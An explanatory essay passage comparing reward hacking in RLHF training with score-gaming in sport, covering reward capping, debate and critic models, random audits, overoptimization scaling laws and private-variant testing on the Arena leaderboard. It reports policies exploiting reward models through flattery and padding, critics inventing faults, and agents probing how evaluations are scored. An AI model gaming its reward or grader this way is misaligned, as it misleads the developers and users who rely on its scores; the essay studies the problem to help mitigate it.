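A developer can cap the whole reward as well as the credit for one criterion. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared each answer's reward with that of a reference answer and passed the difference through an S-shaped curve:

bounded reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_reference))

An answer that scores two points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores four points above gets 0.98. The first two points add 0.38 to the reward and the next two add only 0.10, so the policy gains little from pushing an already high score higher, where a reward model is often least reliable. In tests, the method resisted reward hacking through two passes over the training data, and its win rate on a standard benchmark was at least five percentage points above those of competing methods.

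A cap limits extreme scores but doesn't correct scoring mistakes below it. If flattery raises an answer from slightly worse than the reference to slightly better, the change falls where the reward curve is steepest. Training methods such as GRPO may also undo part of the cap, because they usually rescale rewards within each group. When all the answers in a group are near the cap, rescaling can make tiny differences count as much as large ones.

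### Debate as an appeal

Critique and debate give a judge more information before the verdict, while an appeal corrects it afterwards. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge chooses between them. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help.

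AI advice seems to help people judge claims more accurately when the adviser has an opponent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, about which many already had strong opinions. Some saw two AI models debate each claim, and others consulted a single AI adviser. Accuracy was 10 per cent higher with debate. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics, but both groups improved.

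A gymnastics inquiry is closer to the single adviser, because only the affected gymnast's side may raise an error. A policy that could contest its own grades would have a similar incentive to challenge only the low ones. An opponent rewarded for finding faults would have a reason to challenge the high ones too.

Critics can also invent faults. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested a model trained to find errors in computer code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human contractors for 63 per cent of naturally occurring errors. But the model also reported problems that didn't exist, and it did this more often alone than people did when working with it.

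These experiments measured whether help improved verdicts or critiques, but did not train a policy on the improved verdicts long enough to see whether reward hacking returned. A policy trained that long might learn to write answers whose faults are hard for a critic to explain, just as skaters facing stricter GOE rules may learn to hide a bad edge.

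## How does an RL policy differ from an athlete?

A policy in training gets thousands of times as many scored attempts as an athlete does in a season, and it has no body, career or pride to restrain it. Training has rough substitutes for some of these restraints, but most are narrower. Public chatbot leaderboards fall in between, because the companies competing on them have reputations to protect and rivals who complain.

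### Twenty programmes or 125,000 answers

If a figure skater enters ten competitions in a season and performs a short programme and a free skate at each, the judges score 20 programmes containing about 190 jumps, spins and other elements in total.

In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy went through 12,519 questions five times. GRPO has to compare at least two answers to each question, so the grader scored at least 125,000 answers. With eight answers per question, the total would be about 500,000. The skater would need more than 6,000 seasons to reach the lower figure.

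The number of attempts matters most for tricks that a performer finds by accident. If a trick turns up once in 10,000 attempts, the policy will find it about a dozen times in 125,000 answers, while the skater will find it once in 500 seasons. Each time the trick scores well, training makes the policy a little more likely to repeat it.

This comparison exaggerates the gap between an athlete and an RL policy, though. Skaters practise for hours a day, and a coach's reaction can stand in for a score. They can also read the code of points, so they don't have to discover what scores well by trial and error, as Mahmoud's policy did.

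### Injuries and ruined careers

Physical risk keeps athletes away from some high-scoring moves. A skater can practise only so many quadruple jumps before her joints suffer, and a gymnast who misjudges a dismount can break her neck. But these limits don't deter athletes from exploits that take little effort. A taekwondo fighter probably tires less from light touches with the front leg than from powerful kicks, which gives the fighter a reason to game the scoring.

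A false sentence takes a policy no more effort than a true one. Developers can penalise some tricks, for example by subtracting a little reward for every extra word. This discourages padding, but the penalty is the same for a false sentence as for a true one of the same length.

An athlete who cheats also risks losing a medal and years of competition. That risk deters athletes from breaking the rules, but not from exploiting them. Boris Onishchenko was disqualified for using a rigged sword, but a skater who saved every jump for the second half risked no penalty.

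A developer can likewise throw away a policy that has learned to cheat. But the decision comes after the training, so it can't deter the policy from anything. A closer substitute is a random audit with a heavy penalty. Suppose a trick adds 0.5 to the reward and a stronger grader checks 1 per cent of the answers. The trick pays on average unless the penalty is above 49.5 points:

(0.99 × 0.5) − (0.01 × 49.5) = 0

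One disqualification can warn every athlete in a sport, but an RL policy learns mainly from penalties on its own answers. Audits therefore have to catch a trick repeatedly, and huge but rare penalties make the training signal noisy.

### Pride, rivals and memory

Many athletes care about how their sport looks, and some would rather lose a few points than perform an ugly routine. Competition weakens this restraint, as it did with late jumps.

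In RL training, the closest equivalent to an athlete's pride is the starting model's habits. The model learned them largely from human writing, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from them. But the penalty applies to any change in what the policy writes, so it discourages clearer explanations as well as more flattery.

Rivals restrain gaming more directly, because they lose when another athlete's trick works. Coaches file inquiries, journalists report the complaints, and federations sometimes change the rules. The ISU did so within months of Alina Zagitova's Olympic win, too late to affect her medal. Rivals may also copy a tactic instead of complaining about it.

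A policy's answers compete with one another for reward, but they all come from the same policy, so there is no rival to object to an undeserved score. Developers can train a critic or a debating opponent to fill that role, though critics sometimes report faults that don't exist.

Judges, unlike a fixed reward model, also remember earlier performances. A judge who has seen the same contorted spin from 20 skaters may stop being impressed by it, although the same memory gives famous skaters their advantage. If a fixed reward model gives a bonus for ending with good wishes, the ten-thousandth answer that does so gets the same bonus as the first. Developers can compensate by collecting new human comparisons during training and retraining the reward model on them. This can work only if the raters notice the habit, which is hard for a rater who sees just one or two of the answers.

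### Measuring the pressure

Researchers usually measure how hard a policy has been pushed towards a high score by its KL divergence from the starting model. To calculate this, they divide the probability that the trained policy writes an answer by the probability that the starting model writes it, take the logarithm, and average the result over answers sampled from the policy.

If training changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is 0. If the starting model gives a particular answer once in 100 attempts and the trained policy always gives it, the ratio for that answer is 100 and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6.

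Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to find out when a rising score stops indicating better answers. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its preferences as correct. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

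They compared RL with a simpler method called best-of-*n*, in which a model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the best. This involves no training of the policy, and its KL divergence has a known formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1) ÷ n

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true reward followed these curves:

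- Best-of-*n*: true reward = d(a − b d)
- RL: true reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, *a* describes how much quality improves at first, and *b* describes how much the reward model's errors reduce quality as the answers become less like those it was trained on.

The table shows the RL curve for the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4. The starting model has a true reward of 0.

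| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 0.07 |

The peak is at log d = a/b − 1, which here is a distance of about 4.5. By a distance of 12, nearly all the improvement is gone. The small reward model's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the peak.

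Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* curve to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still predicted well when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so quality held up for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat guessing. They tried only two policy sizes, and the larger policy gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

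The KL penalty is a limited substitute for an athlete's pride. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that, at any given distance from the starting model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not give the policy an athlete's preference for honest tactics. The paper warns that this result might depend on its training settings, and Coste and colleagues later found a small penalty useful in their experiment with reward model ensembles.

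KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. RL needed a much larger divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change its wording in ways that don't affect the reward. A large divergence can therefore mean heavy gaming in one run and harmless rephrasing in another.

### Retraining the judge

The RL curve gives an idea of how much a judge with an updated memory could help. Suppose a developer divides the training into *k* equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that this raises the final true reward by:

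b × d × log k

With the invented values above, one run to a distance of 8 earns 1.35 points, while four rounds of distance 2 earn 1.45 points each, or about 5.8 in total. That total is probably too optimistic, because later rounds start from a better policy, which may have less room to improve. The curve also is not accurate at very short distances.

Retraining also doesn't remove the losses already built into *a*, such as those from random errors in the reward model. It wouldn't correct the raters' own mistakes either. In this experiment the large model was right by definition, but real raters who enjoy flattery would reward it again in every round.

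### What later work has changed

The RL curve also describes training that uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. The curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact formula may not matter much. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

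Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but no neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL limit of *K*, the improvement a policy can achieve is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, optimising the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks making the policy worse. The maximum improvement grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If it followed the formula exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40 per cent.

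To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on different numbers of comparisons in that range and had each score 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In their main test, the formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in *M*. A formula using log *M* without the square root did almost as well. They used best-of-*n* and a mathematical stand-in for RL, and another model supplied the preferences. The rule still needs testing with human raters and actual policy training.

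All these curves describe policies that drift into a reward model's weak spots. They may not hold for what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial Goodhart, where the performer has its own goals. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to behave this way and warned that stronger ones might not follow the same curves. In August 2026 METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

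That makes the newest agents more like a coach with a code of points than the models that produced the curves were, and they may now have advantages over athletes besides making more attempts.

### Leaderboards with human voters

AI developers also compete in public for human approval. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Users had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). The site turns votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use for pairwise preferences.

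The developers here resemble national teams. They have money and reputations at stake, they choose which models to enter, and their rivals watch them. The voters resemble judges, except that they don't know whose answers they are reading. Unlike a skating team, a developer can also perform many times in private and publish only the best score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied data on 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. It found none from academic laboratories in that period. The paper's version for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, still reports 27 variants from one provider.

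Meta's Maverick model then rose to second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled users who found it worse than lower-ranked models. One possible reason, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the ranked version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one users got.

Private testing also provides practice material. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena's operator objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

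### The best of 27

Suppose 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, with errors that follow a bell curve. A single variant has a 2.3 per cent chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is much larger:

1 − 0.9772^27 = about 46 per cent

On average, the highest-scoring of the 27 variants is 2.0 standard errors above its true level. A published margin of error is usually about two standard errors, so choosing that variant inflates the score by roughly one margin of error.

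In September 2026, the leading model scored 1507 ± 5 after 27,189 votes, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly summary of the rankings. If each variant received that many votes, the best of 27 would gain about five points. The November *AI大模型周榜* (2026) showed only two points between seventh place and tenth.

The bonus is larger when each variant has fewer votes. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. But a developer who could publish either score would choose 1069.

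Real variants differ, so the highest-scoring one is probably better as well as luckier. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, and the versions scored 38 points apart. This is the operator's best argument for private testing, because testing helps developers find their strongest model, and users benefit if the developers then release it.

### The operator's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for. Larger companies submitted more, it said, because they developed more models.

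The two sides also disagreed about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. It put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The September margin gives a similar answer, since five points becomes about 15 with a ninth of the votes.

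LMArena added that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant's score is 15 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 27,000 votes reduce the error to 1.5 points on average. The score can still be too high on launch day, when most people are paying attention.

Neither side was neutral. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. They began their study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models. Complaints in sport often start this way, and a rival's complaint can still be right.

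Arena now earns money from the companies it ranks. Constantin reports annualised revenue of $100 million from evaluations sold to AI developers and other businesses. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put its value at $3.1 billion in October. Arena has reason to keep these customers happy, but also to protect the ranking's credibility, because its business depends on it.

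### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants a provider could test, perhaps to three at a time. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated on 30 April 2026, does neither. Providers may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete.

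If a provider has tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. A provider that offers a model on Arena before its public launch must confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Once Arena begins testing a public model, the provider can't stop the test.

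New votes remove any advantage a variant gained by luck, but not an advantage that comes from a taste the voters share. If voters like cheerful answers full of headings, the most cheerful of 27 variants will keep its lead however many people vote.
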